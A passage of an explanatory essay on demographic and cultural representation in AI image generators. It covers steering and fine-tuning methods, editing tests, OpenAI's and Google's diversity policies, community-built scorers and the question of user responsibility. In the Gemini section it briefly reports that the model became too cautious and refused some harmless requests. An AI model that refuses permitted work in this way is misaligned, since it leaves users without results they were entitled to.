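3. It removes any existing trace of the listed attributes from the internal numbers.
4. It adds the chosen attribute's vector, at a strength typical of prompts that name the attribute.

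The last two steps amount to

new = old − existing traces + α × s

where s is the steering vector and α its strength.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the parts separately. Adding the vector alone left an average gap of 16.5 points. Removing the existing traces first reduced the gap to 9.5 points, but then only about 73% of the pictures showed a man when the prompt specified one. Including the check in step 1 raised that share to 99.5% and reduced the gap to 5.1 points.

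The check has a drawback when explicit requests fail. If a user asks for "a woman mover" and the model still generates men, the program will probably detect the gender in the prompt and do nothing. The user might do better to ask for "a mover" and set the target to 100% women, although the researchers tested only equal shares.

EquiSteer also reduced the gaps for race and age on two newer models, SDXL and SANA. It was less effective for body type, which an American participant in De Simone and colleagues' study wanted to control. The body-type gap fell from 31.7 to 22.0 points for SDXL and from 39.0 to 23.1 for SANA.

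Prompts with several subjects are harder for EquiSteer because it adds the same vector to every part of the picture. For such prompts, the gender gap fell from 26.2 to 4.5 points with SDXL, but only from 29.5 to 15.5 with SANA. Alenichev's request for a Black doctor and white children would need one vector for the doctor and another for the children, which EquiSteer can't provide.

### Steering by degrees

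Some attributes, such as age or the curliness of hair, come in degrees. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that gradually adding more of one steering vector is a poor way to produce intermediate degrees. When they tried to move gradually from straight to coily hair in FLUX.1, the hair stayed straight at first and then suddenly curled.

The cause seems to be the way the model represents these attributes. Butt and colleagues prompted for five levels of each one, from straight through wavy to coily in the case of hair. The internal numbers for the middle levels lay well away from the straight line between the two extremes. Their method, KANSteer, therefore fits a curve through all five levels and moves the picture along it:

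new = old + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Here z is the picture's current position on the curve, α is how far to move it, and γ gives the point on the curve at any position. If the curve is straight, this is the same as adding a fixed vector.

The steered pictures passed through the middle levels more smoothly and looked more like the pictures the model makes when a prompt names the level directly. FID, which measures the difference between two sets of pictures, fell from 47.9 to 28.6 on the fastest version of FLUX.1.

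Fitting one curve took 4,000 pictures, so the method is practical for someone building a slider but not for someone who wants a single portrait. FLUX.1 generated all 4,000, so the curve makes the model's existing range easier to use but doesn't extend it. Butt and colleagues didn't test whether the method helps a set of pictures match a target distribution.

### Teaching a model from a few pictures

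Personalisation lets users supply their own pictures of a subject. Researchers introduced two versions, textual inversion and DreamBooth, in August 2022, and both typically need only three to five pictures.

Suppose a user wants the model to depict a particular baijiu cup. Textual inversion adds a new word for the cup and adjusts only that word's embedding until prompts containing it reproduce the user's pictures. DreamBooth instead ties the cup to a rare existing word and adjusts the whole image generator, so the resulting file can be several gigabytes.

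Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to adjust the generator. It leaves the existing weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + B × A

W is a table of weights, and B and A are much smaller tables. For example, if W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 1,000 columns, then W contains a million numbers, while B and A together contain only 8,000. The user needs a downloadable model, a good graphics card or a paid service, and some patience with the software.

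Textual inversion can only find an embedding for something the generator can already draw, but DreamBooth and LoRA change the generator, so they can add new shapes. The Chinese writer who couldn't get baijiu cups from Stable Diffusion 3 might have succeeded by fine-tuning it on a few photographs of them.

Teaching a model a way of life is much harder than teaching it a cup. Five photographs of one street in Nairobi would mostly teach it that street, along with the weather and the camera angle. To convey what the city is like, the user would need photographs of many streets and would have to choose which ones. In De Simone and colleagues' terms, she would be selecting the capta herself.

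### Models for one culture

Some developers have adapted a model for a whole country. The Tokyo company rinna trained Japanese Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, on about 100 million images with Japanese captions. The developers first trained a new text encoder while leaving the image generator unchanged, so that the model could process Japanese. They then trained the two together, and only this stage could change the images it produces.

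A much smaller collection can also help. SCoFT, a 2024 method from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, adjusts Stable Diffusion using pictures and captions that people chose to represent their own cultures. In a study, 51 participants from five countries judged the new pictures more culturally relevant and less stereotyped than the original model's. Both projects started from versions of Stable Diffusion that are now old.

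Users can't assume that a model will default to the surroundings of the country where it was made. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested five families of downloadable models, several of them from Chinese companies, with English prompts about six countries. When the prompt named no country, the pictures most closely resembled those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1 and little difference between the models. Prompts in Chinese might have given a different result.

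### Can editing repair a picture?

Many products let users keep a picture and ask for a change, which the artists in de Groote and Riccio's study couldn't do. Users can then try to fix one wrong detail in a picture they otherwise like. However, Seo and colleagues cite earlier work in which cultural errors often came back after several edits, and they also ran their own test.

Researchers started with generated pictures for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. They told an editing model to change each picture to represent, for example, a traditional house in Korea, and repeated the instruction on each result for a total of five edits. People who knew the country well rated the original and three of the edited versions for image quality and cultural accuracy.

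The human ratings fell sharply over the five edits for most combinations of model and country. CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text, stayed level or rose slightly, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline.

Each rating was an average of image quality and cultural accuracy, so the ratings may have fallen partly because the pictures looked worse. A second automatic measure, which uses yes-or-no questions based on Wikipedia articles about the culture, also fell, so image quality probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But most users would ask for a specific change, such as a different cup or skyline, rather than repeat the same broad instruction five times.

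Another test came closer to that. The researchers started with a plain green mannequin and asked for a local background, local writing, food, clothes and accessories, one after another. Image quality declined as the edits accumulated. The writing was often gibberish, and the accessories, which were added last, were rated lowest for image quality.

The editing models also tended to make superficial changes. When Seo and colleagues asked them to restyle a whole picture for another country, they often added a flag or changed the colours but kept the original clothes and buildings. Pictures restyled for countries other than the United States often became drawings or paintings, whereas those restyled as American remained photographic.

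All of these were downloadable models, and current commercial editors may do better. Until somebody tests them the same way, it seems sensible to ask for one specific change at a time and to compare the result with the first picture as well as the previous one. If several attempts at the same detail fail, starting again from the first picture at least avoids the damage accumulated over repeated edits.

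### Which failures can each method reach?

The five causes of failure call for different methods, and the technical demands rise towards the bottom of the table:

| Cause | Methods that can reach it | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't settled what she wants | Questions with sample pictures | Time to compare alternatives |
| She doesn't say it | Questions, or a declared mix | A prompt box and a program that writes the prompts |
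| Words can't carry it | Reference pictures, textual inversion or a specific edit | A few pictures, or a result worth editing |
| The model overrides it | Steering, DreamBooth or LoRA | A downloadable model and some technical skill |
| The model never learned it | DreamBooth, LoRA or a culture-specific model | New training pictures |

It is often hard to tell which row applies. Textual inversion can help because it changes only the embedding of one word. If this produces the right cup, the generator could already draw it and the problem was the wording. If it fails even with good photographs, the generator probably needs new training.

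New pictures may not always be enough either. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and Smith and colleagues argue that compression can discard details that were rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones or cultural objects. If so, no later step could restore them. DreamBooth and LoRA normally don't change the compression program, so they would have the same limit.

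Smith and colleagues give no measurements for this claim, but it would be easy to check by compressing a photograph of a baijiu cup and expanding it again, without generating anything. If the cup came out with the wrong shape, the developers would have to retrain the compression program as well.

Users of closed products can't run this check, steer the generation process or train the model on their own computers. They can write better prompts, attach reference pictures and ask for edits. If the model has never learned what they want and a reference picture doesn't convey it, they have to wait for the company to add it or switch to a model they can train themselves.

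## Which representation should an image aim at, and who decides?

Every steering tool needs a target, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose a user asks for twenty pictures of "a doctor" without describing the person. Nizam and Davis's example target for doctors works out to 11 White, 4 Asian, 1 Black and 4 "Other", while parity would give 5 of each.

Products can differ from both. In March 2025, OpenAI reported the racial mix that two of its systems produced for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". The last two rows below scale those results to twenty pictures and sort them into the same four groups:

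| | White | Asian | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nizam and Davis's target for doctors | 11 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Parity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DALL-E 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o's image generator | 13 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

OpenAI averaged over many prompts, so the mix for doctors alone may differ. The newer system is closer to Nizam and Davis's target than DALL-E 3 was, with an alignment error of 0.065 against 0.167, where 0 is a perfect match. By the same measure, it is also closer to parity. But it drew too few Asian people for either target, and its share of Black people was more than three times the share in the target for doctors. A company that promises only "more diverse" pictures hasn't specified which mix it is aiming for.

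Someone who asks for one picture of a doctor has a 55% chance of getting a White doctor under the first target and a 25% chance under parity, and she can't tell from the result which target the product used. The difference is visible only across a set of images, and the largest set is everything the product draws for all its users.

### Six possible aims

A developer could reproduce the mix in the training pictures. The output would then reflect the data rather than anyone's ideals, which would suit a researcher studying how the web depicts doctors. But pictures on the web are not a representative sample of doctors, and their captions lean heavily towards a few English-speaking countries. The developer would also have to decide which pictures to mirror, because those with plain captions can differ from the full set for an occupation, as they did for mechanics in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

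Matching a real population is more defensible. A picture editor illustrating an article about the medical profession doesn't want to mislead readers about who works in it, but she still has to specify which profession and which country. Nizam and Davis's example names no country, although its categories resemble those in American statistics, and an image of a hospital in Nairobi or Seoul would need different figures. A language model supplied the example's figures and gave them a confidence score of 0.82, which is weak evidence that they are right.

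For many prompts, no demographic figures exist. Nobody counts happy people by race, so when a user asks for accurate images of "a happy person", Nizam and Davis's program defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user sets something else. Even good figures have a drawback. If one doctor in twenty is Black because of past barriers to medical school, an accurate set of images presents the effect of those barriers as normal.

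Parity needs no statistics and treats no group as the norm. A child from any group on the list has a good chance of seeing a doctor who looks like her. But each group's share depends on how the list divides people. FairFace, the classifier in DiffusionWorldViewer, has seven racial categories, three of them Asian. Equal shares of those seven would make 8 or 9 of the twenty doctors Asian and about 3 of them White, whereas the shorter list gives 5 of each. Parity can also hide underrepresentation. A campaign to admit more Black students to medical school would gain little from pictures in which a quarter of doctors are already Black.

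Some users want to show a better world, like the participant in De Simone and colleagues' study who hoped his varied Grammy-winning rappers would inspire people. This aim differs from parity. Suppose that 15% of a country's adults are Black (the figure is invented). If medicine were equally open and attractive to everyone, about 3 of the twenty doctors would be Black, compared with 1 in the example target and 5 under parity. But people disagree about what would be better, and a user who receives somebody else's ideal may mistake it for a description of the world as it is.

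The product could instead follow the user, who knows what the picture is for. This works well for anything she specifies, but she hasn't specified the attributes at issue here, so the product has to infer her wishes from her location, language or earlier requests. A user in Tokyo may well want a Japanese doctor, but she may be illustrating a story set in Lagos.

If the system asked her, it wouldn't have to guess. But a picture has too many unspecified details to ask about them all, many users don't care about most of them, and when software requests thousands of pictures automatically, there is nobody to ask.

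These aims suit different purposes, so it would be odd to choose one for every prompt. Asking the user makes sense when she has time and the answer matters to her, and matching a population makes sense when the picture will serve as information. When a user types "a doctor" and wants a picture in ten seconds, the company has to choose for her.

### What happened when companies chose?

In July 2022, OpenAI added a hidden step to DALL-E 2 so that its images would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI's announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, says the system applied this step to any prompt that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The announcement didn't explain how the step worked or offer users a different target.

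That sentence doesn't distinguish between two aims: showing firefighters as they are, and showing a world in which anyone might become one. About half of the world's people are women, but far fewer than half of its firefighters are. Twenty firefighters who matched the world's population would come closer to the second aim but would be inaccurate about firefighters.

OpenAI's evidence was that users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also shows only that users noticed more variety, and the mix of people could still have differed greatly from the world's population.

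OpenAI was more open about its choice a year later. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, and that OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT write more diverse descriptions into users' prompts. OpenAI conceded that the result might not match the population of "every, or even any" culture or region, and that the rewriting could change what a prompt meant. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that weren't human.

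Practical concerns also influenced the outcome. OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how closely they followed its own idea of good behaviour. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. New instructions for ChatGPT raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. Users therefore received images that weren't meant to match any real population and that followed OpenAI's own ideal less closely than they could have.

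In February 2024, three weeks after launching image generation in its Gemini app, Google stopped the app from making pictures of people. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) describes images of racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and of non-white people among the US Founding Fathers.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, still defended the original idea, because Gemini has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But he wrote that a user who asks for "a Black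 teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what she asked for.

Google wanted variety for open prompts, accuracy where history or culture settles the answer, and obedience to explicit requests. This is sensible, but the software has to classify each prompt correctly. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race, yet the date and the army make some depictions inaccurate. "A doctor in the 1950s" is harder to classify. Women and Black people worked as doctors in the 1950s, but in some countries very few did, and the prompt doesn't name a country, so a varied set of twenty images could be accurate for one hospital and quite misleading about most others.

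### What does a diversity instruction cost in accuracy?

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the conflict that Google ran into. The researchers collected 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o labelled each group's race or gender using Wikipedia, and two people who checked 130 entries found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and an old version of Stable Diffusion to show the faces of each group, with and without a phrase calling for diversity, and used FairFace to label the faces.

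For every picture, they counted how many of the seven racial categories the model had handled correctly, either by showing a group that was there or by leaving out one that wasn't. They also calculated

excess = (groups shown − groups really present) / 7

The table gives the results for race with DALL-E 3, with the excess converted back into a number of groups:

| Prompt | Categories handled correctly | Extra racial groups per picture |
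|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| "irrespective of their skin color or races" (shortened) | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same phrase plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Each phrase lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points and added a little under one group per picture. Wan and colleagues report a more dramatic figure, a 182% rise in the excess, which is the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender. The gender figure is so high mainly because the excess started close to zero. The gender results also need checking, since the paper gives identical figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion with one of the phrases.

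The first row is odd because the pictures already showed too many groups before anyone asked for diversity. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may have added some of them, and FairFace may have detected others by mistake, as it did in DiffusionWorldViewer. Comparisons between rows are therefore more reliable than the individual figures.

The last row is the most useful for a developer. Before DALL-E 3 drew the image, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added this to the instructions. Accuracy rose above the level for prompts with no diversity phrase. Variety and historical accuracy conflict much less if the system first checks whether the prompt has a historically correct answer. The same check wouldn't determine who should appear as today's doctors, because the facts depend on which country the user has in mind.

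### What do companies aim at now?

OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-4o's image generator describes a policy much like the one Raghavan outlined for Google. OpenAI wrote that there is no single "correct" balance of characteristics. If a prompt leaves details open, the model should show a relevant range of possibilities, not just the most common group. It should include any attribute the user specifies, even if the result is historically inaccurate. OpenAI also hoped to eventually adapt the model's response to open prompts to each user's location. For prompts with a settled answer, such as "the founding fathers", the people in the images had the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92% with DALL-E 3.

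Even so, OpenAI's measures of progress lean towards parity. One of the two main measures, entropy, is highest when every group is equally common. The other was the share of prompts that produced more than one group in twenty attempts, so nineteen men and one woman would count as a success.

By that second measure, 54% of the prompts about one person produced twenty people of the same gender. Men made up 79% of people overall, and if every prompt had followed that split, fewer than 1% would have produced only one gender. Individual prompts must therefore have been far more lopsided than the total, in different directions or to different degrees. A user who asked for twenty doctors could easily have received twenty men, even though the product's overall figures looked less extreme.

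OpenAI has published less on the subject since. Its safety reports for Images 2.0, in April 2026, and for Images 2.5 contain detailed figures on prohibited content but no section on the mix of people. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of such reports, describes a newer one for Images 2.6 as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. The 2025 policy may still apply, but the reports for 2.0 and 2.5 don't give the figures needed to check it.

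Stating an aim does little to guarantee that a model will meet it. Raghavan wrote that users would want a range of people. Two years later, Balestri's audit found nobody labelled Black or Asian in Gemini's pictures.

### May the user decide for the people pictured?

Both companies say that explicit requests should take priority. This is easy to accept when a user wants a picture of herself or her own street, but many pictures of people show somebody else. If a user asks for a picture of an invented doctor, real people who share the doctor's race, religion or disability may have to deal with viewers who have learned about them from pictures like it.

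For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Rida Qadri and colleagues put the question to South Asian participants from such groups. The participants recognised an outsider's view of South Asia in the pictures. The models failed to draw some local subjects, repeated old tropes about others, and treated the region's dominant cultures as the standard, as with the North Indian dishes. Barve and colleagues' interviews suggest that a user in another country might not have noticed any of this.

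Kelly Avery Mack and colleagues held focus groups with 25 people with disabilities for a 2024 study whose title quotes a complaint, "They only care to show us the wheelchair". The participants kept seeing the same few reductive types, but they disagreed about what a good picture would be. A wheelchair or a white cane makes a disability visible, and someone whose disability has no visible sign may want neither in the picture.

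The case for letting the user decide is still good. A group doesn't own every image of its members, and some worthwhile pictures are unflattering. A journalist may need to show a blind pupil whom a school has left out of a lesson. A cartoonist may want to mock doctors. If users needed a group's permission, somebody would also have to decide who belongs to the group and whose permission counts.

The case is much weaker when the user hasn't expressed a view. Someone who types "a blind person using a braille reader" has probably never thought about where the hands should go, and loses nothing if the model follows people who know. A community's wishes should therefore count for more in setting the default than in overriding an explicit request. To act on those wishes, a developer has to find out what they are and put them in a form a program can use.

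### From 400 photographs to a score

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study led from Microsoft Research, tries to measure preferred representation, which it defines as the way a community wishes to be portrayed in visual media. The researchers worked with three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States.

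Each organisation had already built a library of 400 real photographs, sorted into three to five themes such as education and employment. Each photograph has a detailed description and marks around the important objects. The Kenyan organisation for blind people wanted pictures of blind students in class and at work, because many Kenyans see little point in educating blind people. Its library, like the others, follows the "better world" aim discussed earlier rather than trying to show typical lives, but here the people in the pictures decide what counts as better.

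The researchers turned each library into an automatic judge, called a Community Scorer, in four steps:

1. They took 100 descriptions from the library and had three image models draw each one, which made 300 pictures.
2. One designated lead from the organisation rated every picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).
3. The researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Phi-4-Multimodal, to predict the ratings.
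4. They tested it on up to 120 new pictures per community, made from simpler prompts such as "A blind person cooking", which the same lead also rated.

The leads gave each picture a single overall rating because finer judgments were difficult. For example, one picture might portray a disabled adult like a child, while another left out the disability. The leads found both bad and couldn't consistently say which was worse. When a picture was badly drawn, they also struggled to judge its representation separately from the quality of the drawing.

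To measure agreement, the researchers compared the order in which the scorer and the lead ranked the test pictures:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that the scorer's order is no better than chance. If no pictures tie, a τ of 0.50 means that the scorer puts 75% of the pairs in the lead's order. The table compares the scorers with LLaVAScore, an existing program that rates how well a picture matches its prompt, and with the same Phi-4 model before fine-tuning:

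| Community | Community Scorer | LLaVAScore | Phi-4 before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or low vision, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Little people, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped in all three cases. The advantage over LLaVAScore is less certain. It appeared each time, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For the blind community, a τ of 0.22 means the scorer would order only about 61% of pairs correctly.

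The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untuned model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads considered bad. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. This is an improvement for a user who wants one decent picture, because she can easily make another if the filter rejects a good one.

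The filter may underrate how bad the most offensive pictures are, because it was trained on very few of them. To spare the leads, the researchers had removed such pictures beforehand where they could, such as blind people in blindfolds or people with dwarfism drawn as elves. The filter could also reject the journalist's picture of the excluded pupil, because it learned to reward inclusion. It is therefore better suited to ranking the results of an open prompt than to blocking what a user has deliberately asked for.

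### Can one lead speak for a community?

One person from each community provided all of its ratings. The researchers defend this with a distinction from the philosopher Steve Coyne. A rater can provide evidence of what a group thinks, in which case more raters are better. A rater can also have the authority to speak for the group, as a delegate votes on behalf of members who would each have voted a little differently.

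The Kenyan lead for the blind community did a lot to earn that authority. The organisation represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges. The work began with a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, and more than 50 members then helped make and review photographs on trips to urban and rural schools. After three months, the lead could explain the group's priorities: hands in the right place on a device, blind pupils beside sighted ones, and a variety of school activities. A picture that showed all this would get a high rating even if the braille device was slightly wrong. An outsider would probably have marked it down for the device.

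This is much better than a developer's guess, but it doesn't show that the community as a whole prefers this picture. The consultation reached roughly 2% of the learners the organisation represents. Blind Kenyans outside its schools and colleges, many of them presumably older, may have other priorities. An organisation can also have dominant groups, and Qadri and colleagues' participants complained about such groups within their own region as well as about foreigners.

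Only this community's lead has been tested for consistency. Six months later, the lead rated some of the pictures again, and the two sets of ratings had an agreement of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point. The researchers suggest that the lead had become more alert to mistakes such as an implausible guide dog. If so, the scorer was trained on ratings that the lead would now revise. The scorer's agreement with the lead was 0.24 on the same scale, so the scorer could still improve before the lead's inconsistency becomes the limit.

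Only the lead rated the pictures, so nobody checked whether other members agreed. This would be easy to test by having ten members rate the same fifty pictures and checking whether the lead's ratings were closer to the members' ratings than those were to one another. A poor result would show how much disagreement the single score leaves out. It wouldn't prove that the lead lacked authority, because delegates may reasonably differ from the people they represent.

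### How much do members of a group agree?

There is already some evidence on a different kind of judgment, how harmful people find a picture. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 generated pictures and their prompts. The researchers recruited about equal numbers from each of 30 groups, which combine two genders, three generations and five ethnicities (for example, Black women aged 18 to 27). Each picture received about 32 ratings.

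The overall agreement between raters was only 0.24, where 1 would mean that everyone agreed. To find out whether people agree more with their own group, Rastogi and colleagues used an index:

cohesion = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

An index above 1 means that members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. The index was highest for Black raters aged 18 to 27, at 1.39, followed by Black raters aged 28 to 43, at 1.30. It was lowest, at 0.83, for both East Asian and Latinx raters aged 44 and over, although figures that close to 1 could be due to chance.

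Even young Black raters, the group with the highest figure, disagreed a lot with one another. If they agreed with outsiders at about the overall level of 0.24, their agreement with one another would be about 0.33. One member's ratings would then be a better guide to the others' ratings than an outsider's would, but still not a very good one. In groups with figures below 1, a fellow member's ratings were no better a guide than an outsider's.

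Differences between the broad groups were real but small. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55 (0.5 would mean no difference). For a Black rater compared with a white rater, the probability was 0.57. The gaps were narrower when people judged how harmful others would find the picture (0.52 and 0.53). A developer who knew only a rater's race and gender could therefore predict little about any one rating.

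DIVE probably overstates ordinary disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues chose pictures that had divided earlier raters, all from a collection of attempts to make models misbehave. DIVE's groups are also categories on a recruitment site, and their members had never met. The Kenyan lead, by contrast, had spent three months working out shared priorities with people who had met. Discussion can create real agreement or agreement that quieter members merely put up with, and one person's ratings aren't enough to tell which it is.

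A set of pictures can accommodate some of this disagreement. If a developer kept several members' ratings separate, a program could choose twenty pictures so that every rater liked at least a few, for example some with a visible cane and some without. A scorer trained on a single lead's ratings can't do this because its training data contains only one person's opinion.

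## Do steering tools make the user responsible for how people are represented?

When a user types only "a doctor", the company behind the product has in effect decided who appears in the picture. A steering tool lets the user decide instead. If she then publishes a stereotyped picture that she could have changed, responsibility for it may seem to be hers and no longer the company's.

De Simone and colleagues present their tool as a way to make the choice of a worldview "a conscious end-user decision". They don't conclude that developers have nothing left to answer for, but it is a short step. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

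1. People are responsible for what they knowingly control.
2. Steering tools give users knowledge of a model's defaults and control over who appears.
3. So users who have steering tools are responsible for how their pictures represent people.
4. Responsibility is a fixed sum, so when one party has more of it, the others have less.
5. So steering tools make the company less responsible.

We can call this the transfer argument, because its conclusion is that responsibility passes from the company to the user. Someone could accept that users are responsible for their pictures and still deny that this makes the company any less responsible.

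### Control, knowledge and blame

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deserve praise or blame for what they do voluntarily, and that force and ignorance can make an act involuntary. Philosophers now usually state this as two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a host who serves nuts to a guest who never mentioned his allergy lacks knowledge.

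Ignorance is no excuse when a person should have found out. Most people would blame a host who knew that a guest had an allergy but didn't ask what it was. How much a person should find out depends on what is at stake and how easily they can check. Someone making a birthday card needn't investigate how a model depicts nurses, but a textbook publisher probably should.

Ordinary judgments of blame follow roughly this pattern. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where an AI system had contributed to harm. They used the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory that blame for unintended harm depends on whether a person had a duty to prevent it and whether they could. These conditions predicted fairly well who got more blame. When jurors thought one party met more of the conditions than another, they gave it at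 least as much blame in 84.0% of comparisons, compared with 57.6% if the shares were shuffled at random. The conditions were less good at predicting how much more blame a party got. When two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37.3% of the time.

Someone can have a duty to fix a problem without being to blame for it. Firefighters, for example, have a duty to put out fires they didn't start. Similarly, a user who innocently publishes a misleading picture may have a duty to replace it once a reader explains the problem, and a developer who never intended a stereotype may have a duty to remove it from the next version. The transfer argument is mainly about blame for a particular picture, so even if it is correct, it doesn't establish who should improve future ones.

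### What does the user know?

Suppose the owner of a removal firm needs a picture for a recruitment page. She types "a mover" and gets a man carrying a box. The picture fits her prompt, but she can learn almost nothing from it about the model's default, because a model that drew men and women equally often would still return a man half the time.

OpenAI is much better placed than a user to find out what its models draw by default, because its products produce billions of pictures a week and it could measure a default that no single user would notice. A tool with charts could pass some of this knowledge on to users, but only if the charts are accurate and cover the attributes that matter. DiffusionWorldViewer's charts put most of the residents of a retirement home in their twenties, and they couldn't have shown that Nairobi's skyline was missing.

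Users also differ in what they can notice. The Kenyan participant in De Simone and colleagues' study saw at once that a savanna was the wrong background for Nairobi. An American who had never been there might have published the same picture without noticing the mistake. If responsibility depended only on knowledge, the Kenyan would be more responsible for such a picture than the American, just because he knows his own country. The usual reply is that the American should have checked. That is reasonable for a travel guide, but it asks a lot of someone illustrating a party invitation.

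*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that systems could make responsibility clearer by revealing the assumptions and value judgments behind their output. Nizam and Davis's program does something similar. For each request, it saves the target distribution, the sources for it and a confidence score. An outsider could use this record to check whether the user chose equal shares or the program defaulted to them because it found no statistics.

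### Most people leave defaults alone

Even an accurate and well-placed control makes little difference if hardly anyone uses it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

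If the groups were otherwise alike, comparing the first with the third shows that at least 37 of every 100 people in the first group kept a default they would have rejected if simply asked. Leaving a default in place is therefore weak evidence that a person agrees with it.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a considerable effect on average, though several of the studies found no clear effect and two found the opposite. None of the studies were about image generators. The effect may well be stronger for images, because people in these experiments could see that they had a choice, whereas someone who types "a mover" isn't shown that "man" is a default she could change. We can't check this with De Simone and colleagues' study, because the interviewers asked every participant to choose an edit.

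If few users steer, steering tools do little about what the public sees. Suppose (the figures are invented) that men make up 95% of the movers a model draws, and that each user publishes one picture:

| What changes | Men in all published pictures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| One user in ten steers to equal shares | 90.5% |
| One user in ten asks only for women | 85.5% |
| The company lowers the default to 70%, and nobody steers | 70% |

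In this example, a modest change by the company has a larger effect than the most determined efforts of a tenth of the users. The owner of the removal firm can be held responsible for the pictures on her own page, but not for the pattern across everybody's pages, because she has practically no control over it.

### How much control do the tools give?

Steering tools often make the user less responsible than the interface suggests. In a later test of Friedrich and colleagues' method, which aimed for equal numbers of male and female nurses, only 16.2% of the nurses came out as men. When Dai and colleagues prompted Qwen-Image for "a woman mover", every picture they sampled showed a man. A user who has made a reasonable attempt and failed has some control over the result, but not the kind that would justify blaming her for the model's output.

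The developer also chooses what the user can control, and it is odd to hold users responsible for not choosing an option they weren't given. DiffusionWorldViewer's only real-world target, for example, was the population of the United States.

A user's control may also be temporary. Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), the company may change its art style and algorithms, and it asks customers not to depend on any attribute of the service. If a designer spends a week finding a prompt that gets her grandmother's village right, an update could stop that prompt from working.

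The user does, however, have nearly complete control over whether to publish an image. A newspaper editor didn't take the photographs on her front page, and may have had only three to choose from, but she is still responsible for printing one of them. This part of the transfer argument seems to hold. The second premise is doubtful as a claim about what the model draws, but mostly true of what the user shows other people, provided she looks at the picture first and can see what is wrong with it.

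### Who does the work of correction?

Seo and colleagues point out that when cultural errors survive several rounds of editing, the burden of correcting them shifts to users. That burden is very uneven. In the earlier invented family-breakfast example, a user who wants chairs nearly always gets them on the first try, while a user who wants the family on the floor has to try about 20 times. In the study by Basu, Babu and Pruthi, naming the country in the prompt made little difference to American raters but a large difference to Japanese raters.

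Skill matters as well. In De Simone and colleagues' study, the less experienced participants wrote short, generic prompts, while the experienced ones wrote several sentences or even paragraphs. Eleven of the 18 described making many pictures and keeping one, and eight described finishing their pictures in other software such as Photoshop. Some experts trained their own models. Someone without the time or training for this has much less control, even with the same tool.

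Any default fits some people better than others, and a user who wants a purple cat has little reason to complain about having to ask for one. The complaint is more serious when the same people have to make corrections whatever the subject, and when they have to ask for images of ordinary life where they live. A steering tool makes those corrections easier than prompts alone do, but it still leaves these users with work that a better default would spare them and that other users never have to do.

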